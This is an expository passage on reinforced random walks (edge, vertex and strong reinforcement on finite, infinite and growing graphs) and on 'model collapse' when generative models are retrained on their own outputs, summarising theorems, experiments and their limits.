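| 1.5 | 0.17 | to a tenth |
| 2 | 0.5 | to a thousandth |
| 3 | 1.33 | to a hundred-millionth |

The average attraction time is infinite when ρ is at most about 2.618, and finite above that. Cotar and Limic prove that this threshold is the same on every finite graph, although the constant in their upper bound on the probability that attraction takes more than n steps can grow exponentially with the number of edges. On infinite graphs with a limit on the edges per vertex, they could show only that this probability falls at least as fast as some power of n.

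A walk can lose most of its diversity well before the attraction time. In the calculation above, the losing edge would have about 1,000 crossings after a million steps, or 0.1% of the total, so the walk would already be nearly confined in practice, though not yet permanently trapped. When ρ is only slightly above 1, however, we can infer little from the theorem alone about any realistic number of steps.

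Exponential weights trap the walk much faster. If each sample of an output added 0.1 to its logit, its weight after k samples would be W(k) = e^(0.1k). For two options with these weights, Cotar and Limic's formula implies that the probability of attraction at a given step halves about every 14 steps. This inference comes from the urn model and is not a theorem about language models.

Cotar and Limic also describe an experiment with live ants that resembles the two-edge walk. A colony explored an unmarked area from its nest along two branches, and each ant left a chemical trail that influenced those behind it. After early fluctuations, the ants used one branch almost exclusively. The biologists who ran the experiment modelled it with W(k) = k^ρ, where k was the number of ants that had chosen a branch, and compared different values of ρ with the data. The result is evidence of practical confinement,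 but an experiment of limited length cannot show that the ants would never use the other branch again.

### Reinforcing places instead of moves

Reinforcement can also apply to vertices, making the walker more likely to return to places it has visited, regardless of how it reached them. Robin Pemantle introduced this vertex-reinforced random walk in 1988. In its linear form, the walker chooses among neighbouring vertices with probability proportional to one plus the number of visits to each. Reinforcing vertices instead of edges can make linear reinforcement trap the walker.

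Pemantle and Stanislav Volkov proved that the walker on the integer line visits only finitely many vertices, and with positive probability exactly five. They conjectured that it always ends up on five. Tarrès (2004) proved this in *Vertex-Reinforced Random Walk on Z Eventually Gets Stuck on Five Points*, showing that the walker eventually stays on five consecutive vertices and visits each of them infinitely often.

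The middle vertex receives half of all visits in the long run. Its two neighbours share the other half in random proportions α and 1 − α. The outermost vertex on the first neighbour's side receives a number of visits proportional to n^α after n steps, and the one on the other side a number proportional to n^(1 − α). Suppose α is 0.6 and both constants of proportionality are 1. After a million steps, the visits would be roughly:

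| Outer left | Left | Middle | Right | Outer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 | 200,000 | 250 |

When the walker is at the outer right vertex, the next vertex to the right is unvisited and the one to the left has 200,000 visits. Under the vertex rule, the probability of moving outwards is therefore about 1 in 200,000. Under linear edge reinforcement, only crossings of the edge between the outer vertex and its left neighbour would count. The walker has crossed that edge about 500 times, twice for each visit to the outer vertex, so the probability would be about 1 in 500.

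This difference determines whether the walker eventually escapes. With linear edge reinforcement, the probabilities of moving outwards have an infinite sum, just as on a finite graph. With vertex reinforcement, visits elsewhere on the line make the walker increasingly likely to turn back, and the sum is finite.

For an AI system, the edge rule corresponds to training that makes an idea more likely only as a continuation of the particular thought that led to it. The vertex rule corresponds to training that makes the idea more likely from every neighbouring thought. If training generalises in the second way, the guarantee that a walk with linear reinforcement never abandons an edge would be little reassurance. This comparison is an inference, since neither rule is an established description of a language model.

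Volkov (1999), in *Vertex-Reinforced Random Walk on Arbitrary Graphs*, identifies "trapping subgraphs". A linearly vertex-reinforced walk that reaches one has a positive probability of never leaving it. The simplest kind consists of a core vertex, a shell of its neighbours, and a boundary of the shell's other neighbours. The core must not belong to a triangle, and no boundary vertex may be adjacent to every shell vertex. When the walk is trapped, the core and the shell each receive half of the visits in the long run, and the boundary's share shrinks to zero. Five consecutive points on the integer line have this structure.

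Another kind is built around a clique, a group of vertices that are all adjacent to one another. One example is a clique of four in which no outside vertex is adjacent to more than two members. If the walk settles there, each member receives a quarter of the visits in the long run. After n steps, an outside vertex adjacent to one member has been visited roughly n^(1/3) times, and one adjacent to two members roughly n^(2/3) times. For a million steps, those powers are 100 and 10,000.

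Volkov shows that every graph with a limit on the number of edges per vertex contains a trapping subgraph, so the walk has a positive probability of visiting only finitely many vertices. He proves that the walk is certain to do this on trees with such a limit and conjectures the same for the other graphs.

Strong reinforcement of vertices can also trap a walk less severely than strong reinforcement of edges. *Strongly Vertex-Reinforced-Random-Walk on a Complete Graph* (Benaim, Raimond and Schapira, 2012) studies finite graphs in which every vertex is adjacent to every other. A vertex's weight is (1 + number of visits)^α, with α above 1, and the walker must move at every step. The walker eventually settles on a random set of at least two vertices and visits them equally often.

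The possible size of that set depends on α. Suppose the walk divides its time equally among m vertices and one of them gains a small lead. Reinforcement increases the lead at a rate of α − 1, while the requirement to move away after each visit reduces it at a rate of α/(m − 1). Equal sharing is stable when the second rate is larger. For three or more vertices, this means α must be below (m − 1)/(m − 2), which is 2 for three vertices, 1.5 for four and about 1.33 for five. When α is above 2, the set can contain only two vertices.

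The next table compares the possible outcomes on a complete graph of at least eight vertices when the exponent is 1.15.

| What gains weight | Where the walk ends up |
|---|---|
| Edges | On one edge, alternating between its two ends |
| Vertices, and the walker must move | On between two and eight vertices, visited equally often |
| Vertices, and the walker may stay where it is | On one vertex |

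If the walker can stay where it is, every step is a draw from the same urn, with one colour for each vertex, so by Rubin's argument the walker eventually stays at one vertex for good. A model that repeatedly answers the same multiple-choice question is closer to this case, because it can give the same answer twice in a row.

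## What happens when the graph is infinite or grows as it is explored?

On an infinite graph, a linearly reinforced walk still never gets permanently trapped, as long as every vertex has finitely many edges. But it can leave every place it has visited and never come back, which is impossible on a finite graph. The shape of the graph and the size of the initial weights determine whether this happens.

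### Recurrence and transience

*Phase transitions for edge-reinforced random walks on the half-line* (Akahori, Collevecchio and Takei, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of long-run behaviour. A recurrent walk visits every vertex infinitely often, while a transient walk visits every vertex only finitely often. A localised walk keeps returning to only a finite set of vertices.

Only localisation traps a walker permanently. A recurrent walker on an infinite graph visits every vertex infinitely often, however distant, and a transient walker eventually leaves any finite region for good.

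In 1921, George Pólya proved that a random walk without reinforcement is certain to return to its starting point on a one- or two-dimensional grid. On a three-dimensional grid, the probability of returning is only about 34%.

As on a finite graph, linear reinforcement rules out localisation because a walker who keeps returning to a vertex also keeps returning to its neighbours. For grids, Sabot and Zeng (2015) prove in *A random Schrödinger operator associated with the Vertex Reinforced Jump Process* that, for any given initial weight, the walk is either recurrent with probability 1 or transient with probability 1.

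Some recurrent walks are also positive recurrent, which means that the walker spends a positive share of its time at each vertex. On an infinite graph, these shares must still add up to 1, so nearly all of them are tiny. A walk can therefore return to every vertex infinitely often and still spend nearly all of its time in a finite region.

### Branching against reinforcement on a tree

In 1988, Robin Pemantle proved that the linearly reinforced walk on an infinite binary tree is recurrent if the initial weights are below a critical value and transient if they are above it. Mathematicians call this switch a phase transition.

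On the tree, frozen weights tend to shrink from one level to the next, because the edge leading back has already gained weight when the walker first reaches a vertex. This makes escape harder, but the number of edges doubles at every level, which gives the walker more ways out.

Michel (2020), in a thesis titled *Linearly Edge-Reinforced Random Walks*, works out the balance for random trees whose vertices have m onward edges on average. Let A be the frozen probability of taking a particular onward edge, divided by the frozen probability of turning back. If the tree is infinite, the walk is transient when

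m × (average of A^(1/4)) > 1

and recurrent otherwise. If edges start at 1 and each crossing adds 1, the average of A^(1/4) is about 0.85. On a binary tree the product is then 1.69, so the walker escapes. It would do so on any of these trees with more than about 1.18 onward edges per vertex.

The next table expresses the threshold in two equivalent ways, since only the ratio of reinforcement to initial weight matters.

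| Average number of onward edges | Smallest addition per crossing that makes the walk recurrent, if edges start at 1 | Largest initial weight that makes it recurrent, if each crossing adds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.64 |
| 1.5 | 2.35 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 4.29 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 8.07 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 15.52 | 0.06 |

For trees with many branches, the smallest such addition is about 3.7 times the average number of onward edges. Even when the walk is recurrent, the average time until the walker first returns to the root is infinite, because a few runs take extremely long to return.

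A tree of partial texts has many branches, so only very heavy reinforcement would stop a free walker from escaping. But a language model starts again near the root with each new answer, so whether the walk is recurrent matters less than how quickly the weights shrink with distance from the root.

### Small initial weights make early steps count for more

As on a finite graph, the walker tends to turn straight back from each new vertex if the initial weights are small, but not if they are large. Suppose every edge of a three-dimensional grid starts at weight 100 and each crossing adds 1. Every vertex has six edges, so the walker turns straight back from a new vertex with probability 101/601, barely more than one in six. Its past has little influence until it has crossed the same edges many times, and by then it may be far from where it started.

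Angel, Crawford and Kozma's *Localization for Linearly Edge Reinforced Random Walks* (2012) proves that the walk is positive recurrent on any graph with a limit on the number of edges per vertex, provided the initial weights are small enough. The threshold for the weights depends only on that limit. "Localization" in the title means that the walker concentrates its time near its starting point, though it never abandons the other vertices, as localisation in the strict sense would require.

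Their theorem about shrinking frozen weights shows how strong this concentration can be. It puts an upper bound on the average of a small power of the weight, such as its fifth root, and this bound falls by a constant factor with each step away from the start. If that factor were 2 for the fifth root, the corresponding bound on a typical weight would fall by a factor of 2^5 = 32 per step, or about 10^15 over ten steps. The walker would still cross those distant edges infinitely often, but too rarely for anyone to observe.

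Large initial weights have the opposite effect on graphs that keep branching, as trees do. Angel and colleagues prove that with such weights the walk is transient if the number of vertices just outside any finite set is at least a fixed fraction of the number inside.

On some graphs, though, a linearly reinforced walker is recurrent however large its equal initial weights are. One of their examples is a binary tree in which a path of n² edges replaces each edge at level n. An ordinary random walker escapes from this graph, but the reinforced walker's frozen weights shrink exponentially along the lengthening paths, and this outweighs the doubling of branches. If ideas formed such a graph, the hardest ones to reach would lie at the end of long chains of reasoning with no side branches.

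### Grids in two, three or more dimensions

Diaconis asked in 1986 whether the walk also has a phase transition on grids. Grids are harder to analyse than trees because they contain cycles, so the walk can't be reduced to independent urns.

In *Edge-reinforced random walk, Vertex-Reinforced Jump Process and the supersymmetric hyperbolic sigma model*, Sabot and Tarrès (2011) prove that the edge-reinforced walk is positive recurrent on a grid of any dimension if the initial weights are small enough. They relate this walk to the vertex-reinforced jump process, in which the walker waits for a random time at each vertex before jumping to a neighbour. The rate of jumping to a neighbour is a fixed number for the connecting edge times 1 plus the time already spent at that neighbour. If two edges have the same number and the walker has spent three units of time at one neighbour and none at the other,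 it is four times as likely to jump to the first.

If the number for each edge is drawn independently from a gamma distribution whose mean is the edge's initial weight, this process and the edge-reinforced walk are equally likely to visit any given sequence of vertices. The spread of the gamma distribution helps explain the phase transition. With initial weights of 100, the numbers typically differ from their mean by about 10%, so the grid is nearly uniform. With initial weights of 0.01, about half of the numbers are below 10^−30, so most routes are almost closed from the start.

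The process also matches a model from the physics of disordered materials, so Sabot and Tarrès could apply existing theorems about that model. In *Transience of Edge-Reinforced Random Walk*, Disertori, Sabot and Tarrès (2014) adapted another argument from the same field to prove that the walk is transient on grids of three or more dimensions when the initial weights are large, which answers Diaconis's question.

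The two-dimensional grid has no such transition. *Limit behavior of linearly edge-reinforced random walks on the half-line* (Hu, Song and Wang, 2026) credits Sabot and Zeng with proving that the walk is recurrent there for any initial weight shared by all edges. Merkl and Rolles had previously proved recurrence only for versions of the grid with each edge replaced by a path of at least 130 edges.

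These results left open whether a three-dimensional walk could switch back and forth between recurrence and transience as the initial weights increase. *Monotonicity and phase transition for the VRJP and the ERRW* (Poudevigne-Auboiron, 2019) proves that it can't, because larger initial weights can only make the walk more transient. There is therefore a single critical value, although the theorem doesn't give its value. The paper also proves that if the ordinary walk with fixed weights is recurrent, adding linear reinforcement leaves it recurrent.

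### How slowly a recurrent walk can explore

The half-line is the graph with vertices 0, 1, 2 and so on, each joined to the next. With linear reinforcement, the walk on it is recurrent exactly when the sum of 1 ÷ (initial weight) over all edges is infinite. If every edge starts with weight 1, the sum is infinite, so the walker is certain to reach every vertex.

The reinforced walker reaches new vertices very slowly. According to a theorem of Masato Takei that Hu and colleagues describe, if each crossing adds 1 to an edge's weight, the farthest vertex reached after n steps is about 0.72 × ln(n) for large n. The walker gets to about vertex 10 after a million steps and vertex 15 after a billion, whereas an ordinary walker typically gets about 1,000 vertices away in a million steps. Each new vertex takes the reinforced walker about four times as long as the one before, so reaching vertex 100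 would take around 10^60 steps.

The walker gets further if distant edges start with larger weights. If the edge from x to x + 1 starts with weight √x, Takei's formula gives a distance of about 48 after a million steps. If the starting weight is x, the distance after n steps grows roughly as √n, as it does without reinforcement. If the starting weights grow as x², the walk is transient.

Hu and colleagues extend Takei's theorem to initial weights with an added logarithmic factor. Suppose the initial weight is ln(x) from x = 2 onwards. This grows slowly, reaching only about 7 at the thousandth vertex. The distance after n steps is then about ln(n) × ln(ln(n)), which is 36 for a million steps, compared with 10 when all edges start at 1. These figures are rough because the formulas are exact only in the limit.

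The same pattern holds for several walkers who share one set of weights. Gantert and colleagues studied any finite number of walkers on the integer line, with a random choice of who moves next. If all edges start with weight 1 and follow the same schedule of increases, all the walkers are recurrent unless the reinforcement is strong, in which case each visits only a finite stretch of the line.

### A tiny change can reverse the long-run outcome

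Akahori and colleagues studied a walk on the half-line in which an edge gains weight only when the walker crosses it from right to left. In their example, the edge from x to x + 1 starts with weight (x + 1)^0.9. After k crossings to the left, its weight is (x + 1)^0.9 × (k + 1)^0.4.

Without reinforcement, this walk would be recurrent. Reinforcement makes it transient, although one might expect the walker to stay closer to familiar edges. This doesn't contradict Poudevigne-Auboiron's theorem, which covers only linear reinforcement in both directions.

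Now suppose that one rightward crossing also adds a little weight. On each edge's 201st crossing, the multiplier rises from 6.335 to 6.345, and from the 202nd crossing on, it follows the original schedule. Each edge is therefore about 0.16% heavier than before, but only between those two crossings. A theorem of Vervoort, which Akahori and colleagues prove in an appendix, shows that this change is enough to make the walk recurrent.

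The two versions behave identically until the walker has crossed some edge 201 times, so no shorter experiment could distinguish them. Yet one walker keeps returning forever and the other doesn't. Language model training matches a reinforced walk only roughly, with errors far larger than 0.16%, so we can't infer from the resemblance whether a model would be recurrent or transient over unlimited training. Estimates of what happens in a given number of steps are less sensitive to such errors.

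Some walks can end in either trapping or escape, depending on chance. Akahori and colleagues give an example in which only the first edge gains weight, by a squared rule, while the edges further out have large fixed weights. The walker stays on the first edge forever with probability 68%, and has a positive probability of drifting away and never returning.

### The walk as a model of new ideas

*Network Dynamics of Innovation Processes* (Iacopini, Milojević and Latora, 2018) models how people discover ideas as an edge-reinforced walk. Each vertex is a concept, each edge is a relation between two concepts, and an innovation is the first visit to a vertex. Every edge starts with weight 1, and each crossing adds a fixed amount, the reinforcement parameter, to represent an association that strengthens with use.

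They compared the model with Heaps' law, an empirical pattern first described for the number of different words in a text. Under this law, the number of distinct items in the first t entries of a sequence, S(t), grows in proportion to t^β. The exponent β is usually below 1, so new items keep appearing but less and less often. If β is 0.5, for example, a sequence 100 times as long has 10 times as many distinct items.

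Iacopini and colleagues first simulated the walk on rings of 100,000 vertices with random shortcuts. Stronger reinforcement lowered the exponent, and with a suitable number of shortcuts they could produce any value between 0 and 1. They then extracted concepts from the abstracts of papers published between 1991 and 2010 in four sciences. They joined concepts that appeared in the same abstract with an edge and used the order of publication to get the real sequence of concepts. For each science, they adjusted the reinforcement until the simulated exponent matched the real one.

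The last column of the table is calculated from their figures. It gives the probability that a walker turns straight back after reaching a new concept with an average number of links, if the concept's other edges are still unused.

| Field | Average links per concept | Exponent β | Fitted reinforcement | Chance of turning straight back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 172 | 0.82 | 330 | 66% |
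| Ecology | 52 | 0.85 | 105 | 68% |
| Economics | 20 | 0.91 | 6 | 27% |
| Mathematics | 19 | 0.87 | 20 | 54% |

The reinforcement for astronomy is 55 times that for economics, but part of the difference comes from the number of links. A concept with more links gives the walker more alternatives, so each crossing must add more weight to have the same effect.

The fits show that a walk with linear reinforcement can slow discovery about as much as it slows in these sciences. They are weak evidence that reinforcement is the cause, because the researchers adjusted one parameter to match one number. A better test is whether the model reproduces patterns the researchers did not fit. In the simulations, concepts recur in bursts, and the gaps between repeats follow a power law, as earlier studies found in real sequences such as edits to Wikipedia. Shuffled versions of the simulated sequences lack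 this clustering.

The power law can't continue indefinitely in the model, because the mathematics network has 48,593 concepts and a linearly reinforced walker eventually visits all of them, so S(t) must level off. Even on an infinite graph, a simulation may be too short to show the long-run pattern. With a reinforcement of 0.01 on the half-line, Takei's formula gives a distance of about 1,400 after a million steps, more than an ordinary walker typically covers. The logarithmic slowdown would become visible only later, and until then the growth could easily be mistaken for a power law.

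Using the network to explain discovery is also a problem because it contains every concept and link that appeared over the 20 years. The walker therefore moves through a network that nobody had in 1991.

### When each discovery adds to the graph

A growing graph avoids this problem. The biologist Stuart Kauffman used the term "adjacent possible" for things that don't exist yet but are one step away from things that do. Each discovery brings further ones within reach, as the transistor eventually did for the mobile phone.

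Francesca Tria and colleagues built this idea into an urn model. Each draw adds ρ balls of the colour drawn, and the first draw of any colour also adds ν + 1 balls, each of a completely new colour. If ν is smaller than ρ, the number of colours drawn after t draws grows as t^(ν/ρ), so reinforcement slows the discovery of new colours but never stops it. With ρ = 4 and ν = 2, for example, the number of colours grows as the square root of the number of draws.

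Di Bona, Bellina and colleagues (2023), in *The dynamics of higher-order novelties*, point out that people also create new things by combining familiar ones. They therefore count new pairs of consecutive items as well as new items. The sequence A, B, A, C, A, B has three distinct items and four distinct pairs (AB, BA, AC and CA). Each count has its own Heaps exponent.

The data were songs played by Last.fm users, words in Project Gutenberg books and words in the titles of scientific papers from Semantic Scholar. Listeners who discovered new songs at the same rate often differed widely in how quickly they produced new pairs. The walk on a fixed network couldn't reproduce this variation. In simulations on networks with an average of four edges per vertex, the two exponents were always nearly equal, and the urns had the same limitation.

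The new model keeps linear reinforcement and adds two ways for the graph to grow, which the paper calls triggering. The first visit to a vertex attaches ν₁ + 1 new vertices to it. The first crossing of any edge adds ν₂ + 1 new edges from the vertex just reached to vertices the walker already knows.

In one of their settings, the reinforcement is 10, ν₁ is 10 and ν₂ is 15. Suppose new edges start with a weight of 1 and the walker has just discovered a vertex with no other connections. The edge back now weighs 11, the edges to new vertices weigh 11 in total and the new edges to known vertices weigh 16 in total. The walker has a 29% chance of turning back, a 29% chance of discovering another vertex and a 42% chance of making a new connection to a known one. In long simulations with these settings, the exponent was 0.56 for items and 0.87 for pairs, so a sequence ten times as long has about 3.6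 times as many distinct items and 7.4 times as many distinct pairs.

Di Bona and colleagues chose the values of ν₁ and ν₂ that best reproduced each sequence's two exponents. The combined error was below 0.1 for about 92% of the 807 Last.fm sequences and for over 99% of the roughly 38,500 sequences of words. For most of the books, ν₂ was larger than ν₁, which suggests that writers more often combine familiar words in new ways than introduce new words.

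The fixed network's failure is more informative than the growing network's success. No reinforcement the researchers tried on the fixed network could separate the two exponents, while the growing network had two adjustable numbers with which to match them. The researchers also note that they can't tell whether the listening patterns reflect people's own tastes or the service's recommendations. The most important limitation is that the model assumes every discovery opens up more of them, so it can't show that a learner will keep finding new ideas.

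Neither study measured how far apart the discoveries were. A listener who plays thousands of new songs, all from one genre, could have the same exponents as someone who explores every genre. So on an infinite or growing graph, a learner can keep finding new items without ever leaving one region.

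## Does retraining on unselected outputs favour what is already common?

Retraining on unselected outputs does not favour common ones on average. If a model learns from exact samples of its own distribution, the expected change in its parameters is zero. The probabilities still change by chance, and this neutral drift can eventually leave only one output if each round of training discards the earlier data. Nearly all of the diversity can survive if the earlier data stay in the training set.

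"Exact" here means that a program draws every token with the probability the model gives it, at a sampling temperature of 1 and without excluding unlikely tokens. "Unselected" means that every sample goes into training, good or bad.

### Why common outputs gain nothing on average

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.8 and answer B a probability of 0.2. Standard training changes the logits in the direction that most increases the sampled answer's log-probability. If the sample is A, A's logit rises by 0.2 times the step size and B's falls by the same amount. If the sample is B, B's logit rises by 0.8 times the step size and A's falls by the same amount. Because A is sampled four times as often but each sample of B changes the logits four times as much, the expected change in A's logit is zero (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0).

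Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, give the general argument. The gradient of the logarithm of p(y), the probability of output y, is the gradient of p(y) divided by p(y). Averaging over exact samples multiplies this by p(y) again, so the two factors cancel:

expected gradient = sum over all y of the gradient of p(y) = gradient of 1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. The argument works for any number of outputs, even if they share parameters.

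This differs from the exponential weights considered earlier, where each sample added a fixed 0.1 to its output's logit. Under that rule, A's logit would gain 0.08 per sample on average and B's only 0.02, so A's lead would tend to grow. Ordinary training on exact samples doesn't have this tendency because each sample raises its output's logit by less when that output is already more probable.

The result covers only the expected change in the parameters. Individual samples still move them, and a step of finite size can slightly change even the expected probabilities. Sumit and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model that repeatedly answered 3,000 trivia questions and trained on its answers. In a single run with exact sampling and one pass over the answers, the answers' average entropy was 0.42 bits per token at the start and 0.43 four rounds later. In their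 standard version, which met neither condition, entropy fell steadily.

In Pólya's urn, as on the star with two edges, the expected share after the next draw equals the current share, which makes the process a martingale. But we can learn little about any single run from a constant average. An average of 80% could mean that A keeps a share near 80% in every run, or that A takes over completely in 80% of runs and disappears in the rest. Which of these happens depends on what the learner does with its old data.

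### Replacing old data or adding to them

In a simple example, a learner only copies frequencies. Each round, it draws 100 samples from its current distribution and sets each output's new probability to that output's share of the samples. Diversity here is the probability that two independent draws from the distribution differ.

After a round, each draw picks one of the 100 samples at random. With probability 1/100, both draws pick the same sample, so they can't differ. Otherwise they pick two separate samples, which are independent draws from the old distribution and differ as often as before. Therefore

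expected new diversity = (1 − 1/100) × old diversity

Expected diversity falls by 1% per round, leaving about 37% of the initial diversity after 100 rounds and 0.004% after 1,000. By then, at least 99.7% of runs have only one output left.

Geneticists use the same mathematics, the Wright–Fisher model, for a gene that has no effect on survival. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares the process to the way rare surnames die out in a small village even though nothing selects against them. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) had already connected this model to the loss of diversity in language models.

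Rare outputs usually disappear first. An output with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of being absent from the first 100 samples, and one with a probability of 0.1% has a 90% chance. The process is still neutral, because the rare outputs that survive a round gain enough on average to balance these losses. An output that starts at 1% becomes the only one left in 1% of runs.

Now suppose the learner starts with 100 real samples and adds 100 of its own in each round without discarding any. After k rounds, counting the real samples as the first, the newest batch makes up 1/k of the pool. Two draws both land in that batch with probability 1/k², and on the same sample within it with probability 1/(100k²). In every other case, they are equivalent to two independent draws from the previous pool. The expected loss is therefore 0.25% in round 2, 0.11% in round 3 and 0.01% in round 10. The fraction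 that survives forever is

(1 − 1/400) × (1 − 1/900) × (1 − 1/1,600) × … ≈ 0.994

So about 99.4% of the diversity of the real samples remains, however long the process continues.

The table adds two intermediate cases, calculated the same way. One learner discards its old data but draws 100 more samples each round than in the last. The other keeps 90% of its old distribution and takes 10% from the newest 100 samples, a rough stand-in for fine-tuning an existing model.

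| What determines the next distribution | Expected loss in round k | Diversity left after 1,000 rounds | Diversity left in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the newest 100 samples | 1% | 0.004% | None |
| Only the newest batch of 100k samples | 1%/k | 94% | None, but halving takes about 10^30 rounds |
| 90% old distribution, 10% newest 100 samples | 0.01% | 90% | None |
| All samples so far | 1%/k² | 99.4% | 99.4% |

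Replacement leads to permanent trapping, as with the die that lost its 2. Accumulation is Pólya's urn drawn in batches, so it produces only lasting skew. The skew is mild here because the 100 real samples act like large initial weights. If an output makes up half of those samples, its final share has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. But accumulation can't supply an output that was missing from the real samples.

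Keeping only some of the old data does not prevent total collapse. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) simulated models that were each trained on data from a fixed number of their most recent predecessors. Including more predecessors only delayed the collapse. When each model was trained on a mixture of the real data and data from all past models, the deviation soon levelled off.

### How much outside data a learner needs

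A small supply of real samples changes the long-run outcome even if the learner discards its old data. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) analyses a learner that draws each sample from an outside source with probability a and otherwise from its own current distribution.

If a is zero, every output's share is a martingale between 0 and 1, so it must converge. Sampling noise stops only when one output has all the probability, so the distribution collapses onto a single output chosen by chance. If a is above zero, however small, the learner never settles on one output for good unless the source has only one. Its distribution keeps fluctuating, but its long-run average is the source's distribution. Borkar calls this "degeneration" to distinguish it from collapse, because at any given time the learner can still be far from that average.

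Gilestro calculates how much diversity remains. If each training set contains n samples from the previous model and m fresh real ones, the long-run expected diversity, as a fraction of the source's, is

m(2n + m − 1) ÷ (n + 2nm + m²)

With a training set of n = 100 samples, one real sample per round preserves 66% of the diversity and ten preserve 95%. With n = 10,000, the figures are almost the same, even though ten samples are only 0.1% of the training set. The diversity preserved depends on the number of real samples per round, because a larger n slows the drift by the same factor as it dilutes the real data.

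This measure mostly reflects common outputs, so preserving a particular rare one takes far more data. An output that occurs once in 10,000 real samples has a 63% chance of appearing in a round that includes about 10,000 of them. The real data must also cover the rare output's subject. In Gilestro's simulation of 1,000 items in ten topics, real data aimed at one topic preserved about half of its rare items, compared with 7% when the same amount was spread over all ten.

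Accumulation and fresh data together can do better than either alone. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies a learner that estimates the mean and spread of a bell curve from a growing pool, without knowing which samples are real. In each round, the newly added real samples make up some share of the whole pool. The estimates converge to the truth exactly when the expected shares sum to infinity over all rounds.

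With batches of equal size, any fixed percentage of real data passes this test. If 1% of each batch is real, the share in round t is about 0.01/t, and the sum of these shares grows without bound. A percentage that shrinks as 1/ln(t) also passes. One that shrinks as 1/√t fails. The total number of real samples still grows without bound in that case, but they arrive too late to correct the much larger pool.

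A system can pass the test and still improve too slowly to be useful. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the estimate of the mean converges at the best possible rate if less than half of each batch is generated, but more slowly above that. In their setup, if 90% is generated, the mean squared error shrinks roughly as 1/t^0.2 over t rounds. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes about 100,000 times as many rounds, compared with ten times as many at the best rate.

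### The experiments behind "model collapse"

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues introduced the term in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), and a later version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model then generated a continuation for each 64-token block of that text, and they trained the next model on the continuations. They repeated this for nine generations.

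They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. It was 34 after training on the real data and rose by 20 to 28 points over the generations trained only on generated text. When each round also included a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly. But the experiment does not isolate neutral drift, because the researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for likely continuations instead of sampling from the model's exact probabilities.

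In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) compared three training loops for image generators. The first used only generated images, the second added a fixed set of real images, and the third added new real images in every round. They measured quality by precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and diversity by recall, roughly the share of real images the generator can match.

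Quality and diversity both fell in the first loop when there was no deliberate bias towards better-looking images. A fixed set of real images slowed the decline but did not stop it. With enough new real images, both measures stabilised at a level that did not depend on the first model.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacement with accumulation. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Each model generated a new dataset the same size as the original, which either replaced the earlier data or was added to it, and the next model was trained from scratch on the result. Error on held-out stories rose under replacement but stayed the same or fell under accumulation.

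Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers ran a version in which the generated collection grew at the same rate but replaced everything before it. Performance still declined, though more slowly than under ordinary replacement. Their theory for a sequence of linear models has the same pattern as the frequency-copying learner. Under accumulation, the error added in round i shrinks as 1/i², so the total stays bounded. When growing batches replace the old data, the added error shrinks only as 1/i, and the total grows without limit.

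### When keeping old data is not enough

Accumulation worked less well when Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on photographs of celebrities. Error still rose, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces continued to vary in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories disappeared. Alemohammad and colleagues also found that quality and diversity declined in a face generator trained on the real images and a growing pool of generated ones.

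Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if the error stays bounded, while Alemohammad and colleagues count any continuing growth in the distance from the real data as a failure. The frequency-copying learner also has an advantage over real networks, because its only error is sampling noise, which averages to zero. A network that blurs fine details does so in every round, and these errors can add up instead of cancelling.

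*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) analyses one such error. A diffusion model creates an image by removing noise step by step, and in practice it stops just before the end to avoid numerical problems. Even if learning is otherwise perfect, the small amount of noise left behind accumulates over the rounds. If each round includes a fixed share of fresh data, the process converges to a mixture of increasingly blurred versions of the real distribution, and the blurring affects fine structure most.

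Fresh data limit how long past errors last. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) shows that if a share α of the training data is fresh in each round and each round's errors are small, the effect of an error from m rounds ago is multiplied by (1 − α)^(2m). After ten rounds, 12% of the effect remains if 10% of the data are fresh, and about a millionth remains if half are. New errors still enter in every round.

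Accumulation can fail quickly in some constructed cases. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) gives examples in which maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a distribution, finds the right answer from enough real data but soon collapses when generated data are added. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, identify a more practical problem. Before fitting a model, analysts often select the most relevant variables, such as a few genes out of thousands. If a model's own labels have moved irrelevant variables to the top of the ranking, collecting more of the same data only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

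### Losing rare outputs and losing quality

"Model collapse" can refer to a loss of variety, a loss of quality or both. Shumailov and colleagues define early collapse as the loss of information about a distribution's tails, its least likely outputs. In late collapse, the distribution bears little resemblance to the original and often has very little variation. In their experiments with language models, later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, which reduces variety. They also produced some text that the first model would almost never have produced, which introduces errors.

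The frequency-copying learner loses only variety. Each of its outputs comes from the original real data, so even after total collapse it could keep repeating a good sentence.

Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, observed almost exactly this combination. They trained a small language model on 10,000 logical expressions that evaluate to true, such as "not (True and False)". A program could check whether each generated expression was also true. They measured diversity as the average number of token changes needed to turn one expression into another.

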